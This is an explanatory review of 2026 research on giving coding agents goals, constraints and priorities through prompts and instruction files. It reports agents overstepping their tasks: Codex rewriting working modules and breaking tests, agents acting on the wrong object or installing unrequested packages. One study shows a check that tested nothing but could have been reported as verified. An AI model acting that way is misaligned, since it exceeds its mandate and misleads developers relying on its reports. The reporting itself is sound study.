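# Giving coding agents goals, constraints and priorities before they start work

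## What a developer can tell a coding agent before it starts

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a software repository over many steps, mostly without a person intervening. It works through a harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, which is the software that supplies the model's tools, standing instructions and other input text. A developer types a request, and the agent changes files and then writes a short message about the changes.

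A coding agent makes many decisions that the request doesn't cover. Developers can try to steer these beforehand by saying what to optimise for, what to rule out, and which requirement takes priority if two conflict. Some write a brief of a few lines for one task, while others write a specification, a longer document that sets out requirements, design and acceptance criteria before any code exists. Many keep an instruction file in the repository, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads in every session. Most of the controlled experiments on how much any of this changes the agent's behaviour date from 2026.

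### The working loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI works. The harness assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model gets, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the developer or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run something, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message instead of a tool call. A single request from the developer can take hundreds of tool calls.

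The developer sees the same cycle as searching, editing and checking. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of the request "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest is about 100 lines, a loop around a single shell tool. None of the eleven searches code with vector embeddings, which match passages by similarity of meaning. The harnesses rely instead on text patterns, file names and syntax trees, so what the agent reads depends heavily on the search terms the model produces. An agent that searches for "export" will find code with that name, but may never open the reporting module that does the same job under another name.

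Early steps also affect later ones. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so files the agent read and code it wrote in early steps remain in the text, at least until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with something shorter. If the first edit imports a particular library, later edits call it, the agent's tests exercise it, and switching would mean undoing all of that. This effect is inferred from how the loop works and has not been measured, but it is a good reason to expect an instruction to help more when given before the first step than in a code review afterwards.

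### What the tests leave open

Developers usually check an agent's work with a test suite, but many different changes can pass the same suite. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this fact in *Precedent or Intent?*. They wrote a small task-manager service in Flask, a Python web framework, and asked agents to add an endpoint, an address where other programs can request data. They then picked six decisions, each with two versions that pass the same hidden tests.

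Researchers first deleted every existing endpoint to see what agents do with nothing to copy. Two Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex CLI made 360 runs in total. All 360 passed the tests, and 359 followed the same preferences. The agents returned identifiers as numbers rather than text. They wrote `project_id` rather than `projectId`, and `completed` rather than `is_completed`. They returned a flat object instead of wrapping it under a `data` key, handled a missing record where it occurred instead of passing the error to a central handler, and translated priority codes with a lookup table instead of a chain of if-statements.

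Zhu and colleagues point out that these are the most direct ways to write the behaviour in Python and Flask. Each alternative adds a conversion, a wrapper, a naming convention or an extra step that the task doesn't call for. An agent that picks an alternative must get it either from precedent (a pattern it copies from the existing code) or from something the developer wrote.

Agents settle larger decisions than those six in the same way. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, sent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts in real repositories without naming any tool. The agent's most common choice was to write its own code instead of adopting a product or library, which it did in 12 of 20 categories. Asked to add feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for some users, it built a configuration system with percentage-based rollout and did not recommend LaunchDarkly,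 a commercial service for the purpose. A team that already pays for such a service would presumably want the agent to ask before building its own. This is a company's own benchmark of a Claude Code version from February 2026, so the particular choices may have changed.

When a request doesn't make clear which object the agent may change, a guess can do damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 69 operational tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, and varied only the wording of the request. Some versions named the exact object, while others said something like "the old one". In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent acted, depending on the model and harness, it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Most of the 2,208 prompts were deliberately vague and the agents ran without confirmation prompts, so these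 rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. They do suggest that an agent given an incomplete request will often guess the missing details and continue.

### A running example

The following example is an illustration, invented for the purpose, and no experiment stands behind it. An online shop has a Python backend. A developer types:

> Add an endpoint that exports a customer's orders.

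The tests check only that the right orders come back, so the agent still has many choices to make. It could produce a CSV file, JSON or an Excel workbook. It could install a data library or use Python's standard library. It could load all the orders into memory first or send them row by row. It could answer the request directly, or start a background job and email a link when the file is ready. It could also tidy up the order code along the way.

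Now the developer adds a four-line brief:

A developer can tell a coding agent to optimise for low memory use, even for a customer with a million orders, and to add no new dependencies or background jobs. The developer can also tell the agent what to do if these instructions conflict. For example, if low memory use conflicts with either constraint, the agent should keep both constraints and report the memory cost.

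| Line | Decisions it settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent fetches orders in batches and writes each row as it arrives. This favours formats that a program can write row by row, such as CSV. |
| 2 | The agent uses Python's own CSV writer, not a data library. An Excel workbook is out unless the repository already has a library for it. |
| 3 | The endpoint answers within the same request. There is no queue, no worker process and no "your export is ready" email. |
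| 4 | Suppose the existing database driver loads the full result before it returns the first row. The agent keeps that driver, accepts the higher memory use and mentions it in its final message. |

The developer still hasn't specified the column names, the date format, whether identifiers are numbers or text, the response for an unknown customer, or whether the agent may change neighbouring code. They could add a line for each. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on the drawbacks of longer instructions and on how well the agent's defaults and the shop's existing code already match what the developer wants.

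### Places and kinds of statement

A developer can give a coding agent goals, constraints and priorities through the system prompt, an instruction file, the task prompt or a plan they agree on before editing starts. In Codex, every item in the prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. The prompt starts with instructions that OpenAI wrote for the particular model. Codex then adds two items in the developer role, first a message about the sandbox (the restricted environment where shell commands run) and then any instructions from the developer's configuration file. Standing user instructions from several sources follow in the user role, with the more specific ones later. A note on the current folder comes next, followed by the request. By role, a line in the configuration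 file therefore outranks both the standing user instructions and the request, which have equal priority.

Claude Code loads the instruction file CLAUDE.md in every session and can read AGENTS.md in its place. Anthropic recommends using the instruction file for rules that should persist, because detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost when Claude Code summarises it. In plan mode, the agent explores the repository and proposes a plan without editing source files, so the developer can correct the plan first.

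For one short rule on one short task, it may hardly matter whether the rule goes in the task prompt or the instruction file. Zhu and colleagues tested the same rule in both places and it worked in all 60 runs each time, although they note that the true success rates could still differ by up to about six percentage points. How long the rule will apply matters more in practice. "Add no new dependencies" could stay in an instruction file for years, but "Optimise for low memory use" probably should not, since next week's task may call for something else.

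The statements themselves come in four kinds:

- A goal names what to optimise, as line 1 of the export brief does.
- A prohibition rules something out, as lines 2 and 3 do.
- A directive prescribes something the agent should do. The brief has none, but "write the file with Python's CSV module" would be one.
- A priority statement settles which of two requirements wins, as line 4 does.

The difference between a prohibition and a directive is smaller than it looks, because that directive and line 2 could easily produce the same code. But the directive leaves the agent less room, since it rules out a better tool that may already be in the repository. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the two kinds of rule had opposite effects on test results when rules were removed one at a time, though the sample was small.

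Real requests mix the kinds and constrain how the agent works as well as what it delivers. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) derives ten categories of constraint from developers' actual exchanges with coding agents and builds a benchmark from them. Of the benchmark's 2,836 constraints, 530 concern testing, 518 the scope of the change, and 512 the order and conduct of the work. Only 49 concern dependencies and builds. The benchmark links constraints in three ways: both must hold, one must come before the other, or one takes priority. In a priority pair, the agent passes if it upholds the higher-ranked constraint, even if it breaks the lower-ranked one. For example, if avoiding new dependencies ranks above limiting memory use, an agent passes when its export endpoint adds no dependency but uses too much memory.

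### Functional success and compliance

An agent's change is functionally successful if it passes the tests for the task, and compliant if the agent kept the stated constraints, whether or not the tests pass. For example, an export endpoint can return every order correctly and pass its tests even though the agent broke a constraint by adding a new data library.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, score the two separately on computer tasks that include directory permissions and access-log reports. For each run, let $T$ be 1 if the agent produced the required result through the required steps, and 0 otherwise. Let $S$ be 1 if it broke none of the task's constraints. Over many runs,

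$$\text{Completion} = E[T], \qquad \text{Compliance} = E[S], \qquad \text{Success} = E[TS].$$

Huang and colleagues tested agents on 48 tasks, each time making one type of information ambiguous or leaving it out. They ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. When goals were unclear or missing, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, while most runs stayed compliant. When constraints were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0. A researcher who looked only at completion would have concluded that stating the constraints makes almost no difference.

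Part of the 73-point drop is built into the experiment. Huang and colleagues hold each run to the full list of constraints, including those the agent never saw, and an agent can comply with an unstated rule only by luck or good judgement. They also deliberately placed tools in the environment that reach protected information or act outside the constraints. The fall in completion is also partly due to the setup, because some agents stopped to ask what the goal was, nobody answered, and the run counted as incomplete.

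The Flask experiments avoid the problem with unseen rules because their constraint concerns a harmless choice between two working versions. In one set of 240 runs, Zhu, Xu and colleagues varied the guidance the agent received on identifiers and response format. The guidance made almost no difference to test results, since 238 of the runs passed the hidden tests. But without guidance, none of 60 runs used the version the developer wanted, while with a written rule, 59 of 60 used that version and passed.

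On larger repositories, the best system that Zhu, Lei and colleagues tested kept 70.1% of individual constraints but satisfied every constraint in only 19.0% of tasks. Adding the constraints raised task completion by an average of 0.7 points across 14 combinations of model and harness. The researchers warn against reading this as proof that the constraints were easy to satisfy, because an agent can finish a task while ignoring them.

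Compliance alone is no better a measure, because an agent that changes nothing still complies with an instruction not to add dependencies. Instructions can also change how much work an agent does without changing its test results. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction files did not significantly change success rates, but logs showed that the agents followed the instructions and did more work as a result.

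### What developers write in instruction files

Instruction files are the only upfront statements that outsiders can read in bulk, because open-source projects publish them. Zhang and colleagues collected 679 from GitHub (486 CLAUDE.md files and 193 rule files for the Cursor editor). They extracted 42,199 rules, dropped duplicates and fragments under 30 characters, and capped each repository at 200 rules, which left 25,532. A language model sorted these into six categories and agreed with human labels 87% of the time on a sample of 200.

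Project-specific context, such as "API key is in .env", is the largest category in these files, at 64.9%. Instructions about the agent's general behaviour ("think step by step") make up 10.8%, tools and process 8.9%, code style 6.5% and architecture 5.8%. Safety prohibitions, such as "do not modify unrelated files", make up the last 3.0%.

The 3.0% figure probably undercounts prohibitions. Each rule got only one category, so a ban on editing a particular folder could easily count as project-specific instead. The length filter also removed short rules, and prohibitions are often short. For example, it would have removed "Add no new dependencies.", which has 24 characters.

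A newer and much larger survey, Zarzycki's *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), gives a higher figure. It found a root AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. An earlier collection, *Agent READMEs* (2025), covered 1,925 repositories but drew them from projects where agents already contributed, so it could not show how common the practice is. In Zarzycki's survey, the median project's instructions are 818 words long, and 77.8% of projects prohibit something. Prohibitions average 15.8% of a project's binding statements, which are those that require, forbid or permit something. Zhang and colleagues divide by everything in the file, including descriptions, which partly explains why their figure differs.

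Rules on code conventions appear in 74.4% of the projects with instructions, rules on building and delivery in 72.6%, and rules on how the agent should work in 67.3%. About half contain a rule that the agent must verify its work before declaring it done. These topic shares are uncertain because language models sorted the statements, and when Zarzycki labelled 60 statements himself, he agreed with the models on the subject area only 43–50% of the time. He agreed with them 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description.

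Coding agents generate some of this text. Claude Code and Codex each have a command that drafts an instruction file, and 15.8% of projects' instructions contain the signature of such a command. The files were edited after creation in four out of five projects, so the draft is often not the final version.

Most rules in the files come without reasons. Zarzycki found no reason attached to 74.0% of binding statements, and only 10.8% of projects cite an incident or other evidence for any rule. He did not test whether reasons change what agents do, but one could matter in the export example. "Introduce no background jobs" might be there because the shop has no worker process to run them, or because customers complained about waiting for an email. If the agent finds a working job queue in the repository, only the second reason still applies.

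## When a written instruction and the existing code disagree

An agent can easily follow the rule "introduce no background jobs" in a repository that has none. But if most of the shop's endpoints already start background jobs, the rule in the brief conflicts with the code the agent reads before it writes anything. Zhu and colleagues designed *Precedent or Intent?* to find out whether agents follow the written instruction or the existing code. In the first stage, the agents had no endpoints to copy, and those runs produced the defaults described in the previous section. In the later stages, the researchers put the endpoints back, changed the pattern in some or all of them, and finally added written guidance that contradicted the code.

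### How strongly agents copy existing code

The experiments included 5,625 runs with four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. Each combination of agent, decision and repository version got 15 runs. The Flask service has six endpoint files, three that create, update and list tasks and three that do the same for projects. The agent has to add an endpoint that returns a single task.

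In one version of the repository, all six files used patterns that the agents do not choose by default, such as text identifiers instead of numeric ones. The agents copied the existing pattern in 359 of 360 runs, even though their defaults had looked almost fixed. For example, they translated priority codes with a lookup table in 59 of 60 runs when there were no endpoints to copy, but in none of 60 when every existing endpoint used a chain of if-statements. A developer who has only watched an agent start new projects therefore knows little about how it will write code in an old one.

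The prompt in these runs told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming the decision. Without that instruction, they might copy less. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein et al., 2026) found code alone to be a much weaker guide. Its repository consistently used the better of two practices on each of ten matters, such as calculating money in whole cents instead of floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. Agents with no written standard used the better practice in only 33% of decisions. The prompt's wording may explain part of the difference between the experiments, as may the close resemblance between the Flask endpoints and the one the agent had to add. Neither experiment separates these causes.

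### Which files they copy

In real repositories, different parts of the code often follow different patterns. Zhu and colleagues reproduced this by changing only the three task files or only the three project files. When only the task files used the alternative pattern, agents adopted it in 347 of 360 runs. When only the project files used it, agents adopted it in 13 of 360. In seven of those 13 runs, agents chose the lookup table, which they prefer anyway, so the project files probably had even less influence than the count suggests.

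Sonnet had the project files in its context in all 45 runs that tested conflicting identifier formats, and in 22 of the transcripts it discussed the conflict before following the task files. The agents had therefore not simply overlooked the project files. These files had some influence when they agreed with the task files. Sonnet used the `data` wrapper in 8 of 15 runs when only the task files had it, and in all 15 when the project files had it too.

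Agents' behavior is harder to predict when a repository is halfway through a change. Agents adopted the alternative in 21% of runs when one of the three task files used it, and in 49% when two did. But which files used it could matter more than how many did. Choosing between `project_id` and `projectId`, Sonnet used `projectId` in 11 of 15 runs when the only example was in the file that lists tasks, but in none when there were two examples, in the files that create and update tasks. For text identifiers, GPT-6 Sol went from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15 when the researchers moved the second of two examples from the create file to the list file and put the other in the update file. Placement had no detectable effect on identifiers for Opus.

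Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the list file has so much influence. The reason may be that the file reads and returns tasks, as the new endpoint does, whereas the other two change them. They also can't tell whether the task files outweigh the project files because of their subject or their location, since the two varied together.

The researchers repeated the comparison of related and less related code in four open-source web services in Python, Go and TypeScript. All 945 working implementations they could classify for error handling followed the code for the same resource, and 355 of 417 did so for the response wrapper. The main exception was Sonnet, which returned a flat object in all 30 runs in the Go repository even though the neighbouring code used a wrapper.

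Suppose the shop's customer endpoints already send rows one at a time, but its order endpoints load everything into memory. An agent adding an order export would probably copy the order endpoints. The developer may regard the customer code as the new standard, but the agent can't learn that from the repository.

### A rule in words and an example in code

In the last stage, Zhu and colleagues made all six endpoints contradict the result they wanted and varied what the prompt contained. They tested two decisions, identifiers as text and a `data` wrapper around the response, with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol. Neither is what the agents do by default, so the guidance had to override both their defaults and the existing code.

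The written rule for identifiers was "Serialize task identifiers as strings in the new endpoint ..." The code example was a fragment such as `"id": str(task.id)`, with no statement about priority. The table shows in how many of 15 runs the agent both passed the hidden tests and used the target version.

| Decision and model | No guidance | Code example | Written rule | Rule and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
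| Text identifiers, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Text identifiers, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| `data` wrapper, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| `data` wrapper, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| All settings, out of 60 | 0 | 38 | 59 | 60 |

The example's total of 38 combines very different results from the models. GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time, while Sonnet never followed it for identifiers. Sonnet did not avoid text identifiers in general, since in the earlier stage it had been the model most likely to adopt them from a single existing file.

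Zhu and colleagues read the example as one more precedent, which competes with the six already in the repository. An agent can't tell from a fragment of code whether to copy it or treat it as an illustration of something else, but the written rule makes this clear. This explanation fits Sonnet's results well, but the experiment can't show that the sentence about priority was responsible. Unlike the example, the rule both put the requirement into words and ranked it above the existing code. No condition stated the requirement without its priority, so a prompt containing only the rule's first sentence might have done just as well.

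Other experiments suggest that a plain statement of the convention is often sufficient. Mohammadi and colleagues put a written engineering standard in a repository whose code contradicted it, and in all 39 trials the agents followed the standard on every contested decision. A developer who wants the new code to differ from the old still has good reason to say that the instruction takes priority, because this takes only a dozen words and makes it clear that the mismatch is intentional.

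It made no measurable difference whether the rule was in the task prompt or the instruction file. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) examined which instruction agents follow when two in different places conflict. In a pilot with nine older models and four artificial conflicts, the system prompt, the project's instruction file and the user's request tied for first place, ahead of instructions in the descriptions of tools and skills (reusable procedures that an agent can load). Only six of the nine models showed that order individually, so developers can't rely on it for any particular model.

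An instruction-file rule also worked in the four open-source services. Every existing handler for the resource returned a flat object, but the rule required the `data` wrapper. None of the 120 runs without the rule used the wrapper, while 117 of the 120 runs with the rule used it and passed the tests. The three failures came from Sonnet in one Python repository, where two runs kept the flat object and one used the wrapper but failed a test.

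The experiments used small tasks in web services and tested one rule at a time, and either choice took the agent almost no effort. Their success rates near 100% don't carry over to instruction files with dozens of rules, where compliance is lower. The experiments also don't cover rules that make the task itself harder, such as a memory limit on the order export.

### When the instruction is out of date

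In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the rule was new and the code was old, so following the rule was always right. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) studied the reverse case. For example, a team moves its code from `print` to Python's logging module but leaves the line about `print` in CLAUDE.md, and the harness still loads that line in every session.

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Each feature required four or five choices between a convention the code used consistently and a different one the instruction file prescribed. There were 16 kinds of choice, and each appeared in both directions across the projects. In some projects the instruction file prescribed `print` and the code used logging, and in others the reverse, so a model's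 general tendency to use logging could not bias the result. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each ran every project twice under each of two conditions, for 320 runs.

With only the outdated file, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code's final message mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those 79 runs still followed the file. In one message, it treated the code as wrong. It listed four existing modules that used logging and other current conventions, and said that they went against CLAUDE.md.

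Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, although the task was only to add a new feature. Those runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one run, Codex replaced a set of named values with plain text constants to follow the file, and the original tests could no longer import the set.

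The agents followed some outdated rules less often than others. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration, while both agents mostly followed it for the other 14 kinds of choice. Mohammadi and colleagues found no such exception for money. When they reversed their experiment so that the standard prescribed worse practices than the code, agents wrote floating-point money calculations because the standard told them to. Agents used the better practice in none of 1,195 decisions with the bad standard, compared with 33% with no standard.

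### Why agents side with the file

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. Both harnesses insert the instruction file into a user message before the task. Claude Code also adds a preamble stating that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Existing code enters the model's context only when the agent opens a file, and it arrives as tool output.

Model developers train models to rank instructions above tool output to stop prompt injection, an attack that hides a command in a web page or file for an agent to obey. Xu and Wu argue that the same training makes the agent prefer an outdated line to the code that disproves it. The line about `print` is phrased as a command, though it only recorded how the code looked at the time.

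They drew two predictions from this account. Agents should follow an outdated file even after noticing the conflict, and adding an instruction that ranks the code first should make them follow the code instead. Both predictions held. Claude Code's emphatic preamble can't be the main cause, because Codex CLI adds nothing similar and followed the file even more often, in 93.9% of choices.

The account is plausible but incomplete. Xu and Wu never varied only the delivery, for example by giving the agent the same outdated line as tool output. In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment, the standard was in a file called STYLE.md, which harnesses don't normally load automatically. The agents presumably had to open it just as they opened the code, and they still followed it in every trial. Agents may therefore follow a rule partly because it is written as a rule, or partly because a task prompt points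 them to the file. Mohammadi and colleagues did not establish the cause.

### One sentence that reverses the choice

For the second condition, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user-level instruction file, which is in the developer's home folder and applies to every project. The sentence tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to "point out each inconsistency" in its final reply. They did not change the outdated project file.

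| Result | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that match the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that report the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrite existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that pass all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Across both agents, the share of choices that matched the code rose by 87.2 percentage points, to 91.4%. The sentence states a priority without describing any particular convention. This comparison is much better evidence for the effect of priority than the Flask experiment, because its two conditions differ only in this sentence. Some of the effect could still come from the second half of the sentence, since an agent that must list inconsistencies has to look for them. Xu and Wu did not test the halves separately.

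They recommend that every developer add the sentence and that harness makers build the rule into their system prompts. But in all 40 projects the file was wrong and the code was right. Suppose the shop's developer keeps the sentence and also writes "send rows one at a time" in the instruction file, because the existing endpoints use too much memory. The file and the code again disagree, so an agent following the sentence would copy the existing endpoints, which the developer wants to avoid. Nobody has tested how agents handle that combination. Whether the sentence helps overall depends on how often instruction files are out of date and how often they describe changes that the code doesn't yet reflect.

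### Outdated paths and commands do less harm

Agents can at least partly recover from some outdated instructions. If a file names a folder that no longer exists, the agent gets an error. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three outdated lines from active open-source projects: a command for running tests, the location of some code, and a description of how to add a component. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code, were asked to fix 22 bugs with the line left as it was, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs.

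Agents used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and the outdated procedure in 55 of 80. They used the outdated location in none of 84 runs, because none of those bugs required the file it named. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three conditions. The clearest drawback was about two extra tool calls per run when Sonnet had the wrong test command (7.8 instead of 5.8), and even that difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

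The test command also had a less visible effect. It ran no tests because the folder no longer existed, but the agents had passed its output through a second command to shorten it, and the shell reported that the second command had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the finished fix tested nothing. Sonnet went on to run real tests in every case, but an agent that stopped after the first check could have reported an untested fix as verified.

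None of the 732 runs changed the instruction file, and no final message suggested changing it. Of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, only 21 mentioned the problem to the developer. Claude Code reported conflicts far more often in Xu and Wu's projects, but there the outdated line concerned the code it was writing. An agent quickly works around a wrong path and then has little reason to mention it, so it runs into the same problem in the next session.

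Correcting the line worked better than deleting it. No run used the old path after the line was corrected, but when it was deleted, 20 of 80 runs in the component project still guessed the old folder, and Sonnet needed as many calls to work out how to run the tests as it had with the wrong command. Deleting an outdated convention is still reasonable, because agents in Mohammadi and colleagues' trials did better with no standard than with a bad one.

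### How often instruction files misdescribe the code

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked two kinds of statement in 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects. Path claims name a file or folder, and dependency rules limit which other parts or outside libraries each part of the system may import code from.

The path claims were mostly accurate. A program could not find the paths in 5.3% of the 41,090 claims. When the researchers checked a sample of the missing paths by hand, fewer than half were real errors, since many were examples or files that a build would create. They estimate a true error rate of 2.2%, similar to the rate for README files, the introductions that projects write for people. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the claims that were correct when written and later became outdated, mostly in the same commit (saved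 set of changes) that moved the code. The remaining 39% had been wrong for a median of 59 days when observation ended. The typical claim had a history of less than two months, so these figures don't show what happens to a file over several years.

The dependency rules were less accurate. Only 184 were specific enough to check, and the researchers confirmed that existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day the rule was written. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers' program missed violations in 5 of a sample of 40 rules that seemed to hold. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file.

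The code had never followed these rules, so they hadn't gone out of date. One banned imports of MUI, a library of interface components, and explained that the team was removing it. The code had 132 such imports when the rule appeared and 74 at the end of the study. Another banned a standard Go package from business code that imported it 107 times. Ghimire and Damian cautiously interpret rules like these as descriptions of the architecture a team wants. Few of the files explain that their rules describe a goal.

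After the rules appeared, new violations were rare. Of 7,480 commits that touched code under a rule, 14 added a confirmed violation. Five of those 14 were among the 1,728 commits with visible signs of a coding agent. That is about 1.8 times the rate for other commits, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The low total doesn't show that agents obeyed the rules, since most changes would never have needed the forbidden import.

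This complicates Xu and Wu's remedy. An agent that always prefers existing code would have 132 examples in favour of importing MUI. Xu and Wu also suggest training models to check descriptions of the code against the code itself, which would catch a false statement such as "we use `print` for progress messages". But a rule that describes a planned change would fail the same check because the work isn't finished yet.

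### Writing rules for code that is changing

The agent can see that a rule and the code disagree, but the repository often contains nothing that shows which of them the team means to keep. The developer has to supply that. Ghimire and Damian suggest stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. In the shop's instruction file, an invented example might be:

> We are replacing the `reports` library with Python's CSV writer. Eleven modules still import it. New code uses the CSV writer, even where neighbouring code does not. Leave existing imports alone unless the task is about them.

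The first two sentences tell the agent that the mismatch is known and temporary. The third gives the rule priority over precedent, but only in new code, as Zhu and colleagues' rule did with the words "in the new endpoint". The last sentence is meant to prevent what happened in the 20 Codex runs that rewrote working modules. No experiment has tested this wording as a whole. Someone must also update the number of modules as the work proceeds and delete the paragraph when it is done. Leaving the number out would avoid the updates.

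Giving a rule its own priority is safer than stating a general preference for either the file or the code. The general sentence from Xu and Wu's experiment suits a developer who works in many repositories with neglected instruction files, where the code is usually the better guide. In a repository whose team maintains its rules and is changing its architecture, that sentence could override the most important rules. Asking the agent to report inconsistencies seems useful in both cases, since agents given this request told the developer about the conflict in all 160 runs without anyone having to look for it first.

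Agents will follow a written rule even when every example in the repository contradicts it, which is useful when the rule is right but dangerous once it is wrong. Claude Code recognised the conflict in nearly every run and still followed the outdated file, so a team can't count on the agent to set aside a rule that no longer applies. Someone has to keep each line of an instruction file accurate, and a long specification makes that more work. A line may not be worth including if the surrounding code already shows the convention consistently. Written rules add most where new code should differ from the old, and someone should review those rules whenever the code changes.

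## Telling the agent what not to introduce or change

A coding agent can follow every convention in a repository and still do more than the developer asked. Along with the order export, it might rename functions in the order module, add a cache and install a library to format dates. Even if the tests pass, someone has to review the extra changes and perhaps remove some. Developers write prohibitions such as "add no new dependencies" to prevent this.

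How much unrequested work an agent does depends heavily on the model and the harness. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents narrow tasks from 115 open-source repositories and compared the files before and after. In one group of tasks, the agent had to write a function's body from the description in the file. OpenHands, an open-source harness, changed that description in 59.3% of runs with GPT-5, while Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2.2%. Claude Code created unrequested files in 4.7% of runs. In 9.8%, it made unnecessary changes to its environment, such as installing packages, according to a language model that read the logs. When the task was to delete files or move code between them, OpenHands with the smaller model Qwen-Coder-30B modified unrelated files in 21.5% of runs.

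These models all date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. Do and colleagues argue that better prompts would not solve the problem, because the agents misuse their tools rather than lack knowledge. But their own remedy combines written guidelines with new tools. It cut misbehaviour by 52% in one harness and 32% in another, and because those totals cover both parts, they don't show that the guidelines had no effect. Tools can block an action outright, which a prompt can't, but adding a sentence to a prompt takes much less work.

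### What harness makers already forbid

Barbaste and colleagues found instructions against unrequested work in the prompts of six of the eleven harnesses they studied. Anthropic tells Claude Code not to add features, refactor or make "improvements" beyond the request. Nous Research rules out incidental refactoring, renaming and reformatting in its Hermes harness. Mistral tells its agent to change as little as possible because "redundant-looking code may be load-bearing." The developers of OpenCode and OpenHands were more concerned about stray files. OpenCode's agent should create a file only when it has to, and OpenHands' agent should never leave several versions of one file under different names.

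Codex is only a partial sixth example, because OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.2 told the agent not to fix unrelated bugs, but the prompts for its newest models do not. Pi, a deliberately small harness, has no such instruction. Its developers leave policy to the user's AGENTS.md and extensions.

Barbaste and colleagues suggest that OpenAI could drop the instruction because newer models have learned the norm. This is a guess, since they read prompts and did not measure behaviour. The rewritten modules in Xu and Wu's experiment show that newer models can still do more than they were asked, at least when an instruction file encourages it.

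A developer who writes "don't refactor unrelated code" for Claude Code is therefore probably repeating an instruction the agent already has, while in Pi it may be the only instruction on the subject. None of the phrases that Barbaste and colleagues quote mentions new packages, so a rule about dependencies is less likely to be redundant.

### Whether rules help agents fix bugs

Zhang and colleagues tested rules in more than 5,000 runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects with hidden tests for each fix. They concluded that developers should tell agents what not to do and be wary of telling them what to do.

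The experiments report pass rates, so they can show whether "do not refactor unrelated code" changed the agent's chance of fixing the bug. They can't show whether it reduced refactoring, which is usually what a developer wants from that instruction.

The first experiment used 58 tasks that the agent solved in 30% to 70% of attempts when it had no rules. In each condition, the agent received a different kind of rule file.

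| Rules supplied | Tasks passed, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 (50.0%) |
| Curated best-practice rules | 37 (63.8%) |
| Three community rule files drawn at random | 37 (63.8%) |
| Popular community rules | 35 (60.3%) |
| Rules from the wrong field, such as React rules for a Python task | 34 (58.6%) |
| Rules from the right field | 33 (56.9%) |
| Popular rules with the sentences shuffled | 33 (56.9%) |
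| Only files originally written as CLAUDE.md | 33 (56.9%) |

Random rules did as well as curated ones, and rules for the wrong field did slightly better than rules for the right one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which any structured set of coding instructions makes the agent work more carefully and their content matters much less. They did not compare the rule files with a single sentence such as "follow best practices", which they say would be a sharper test.

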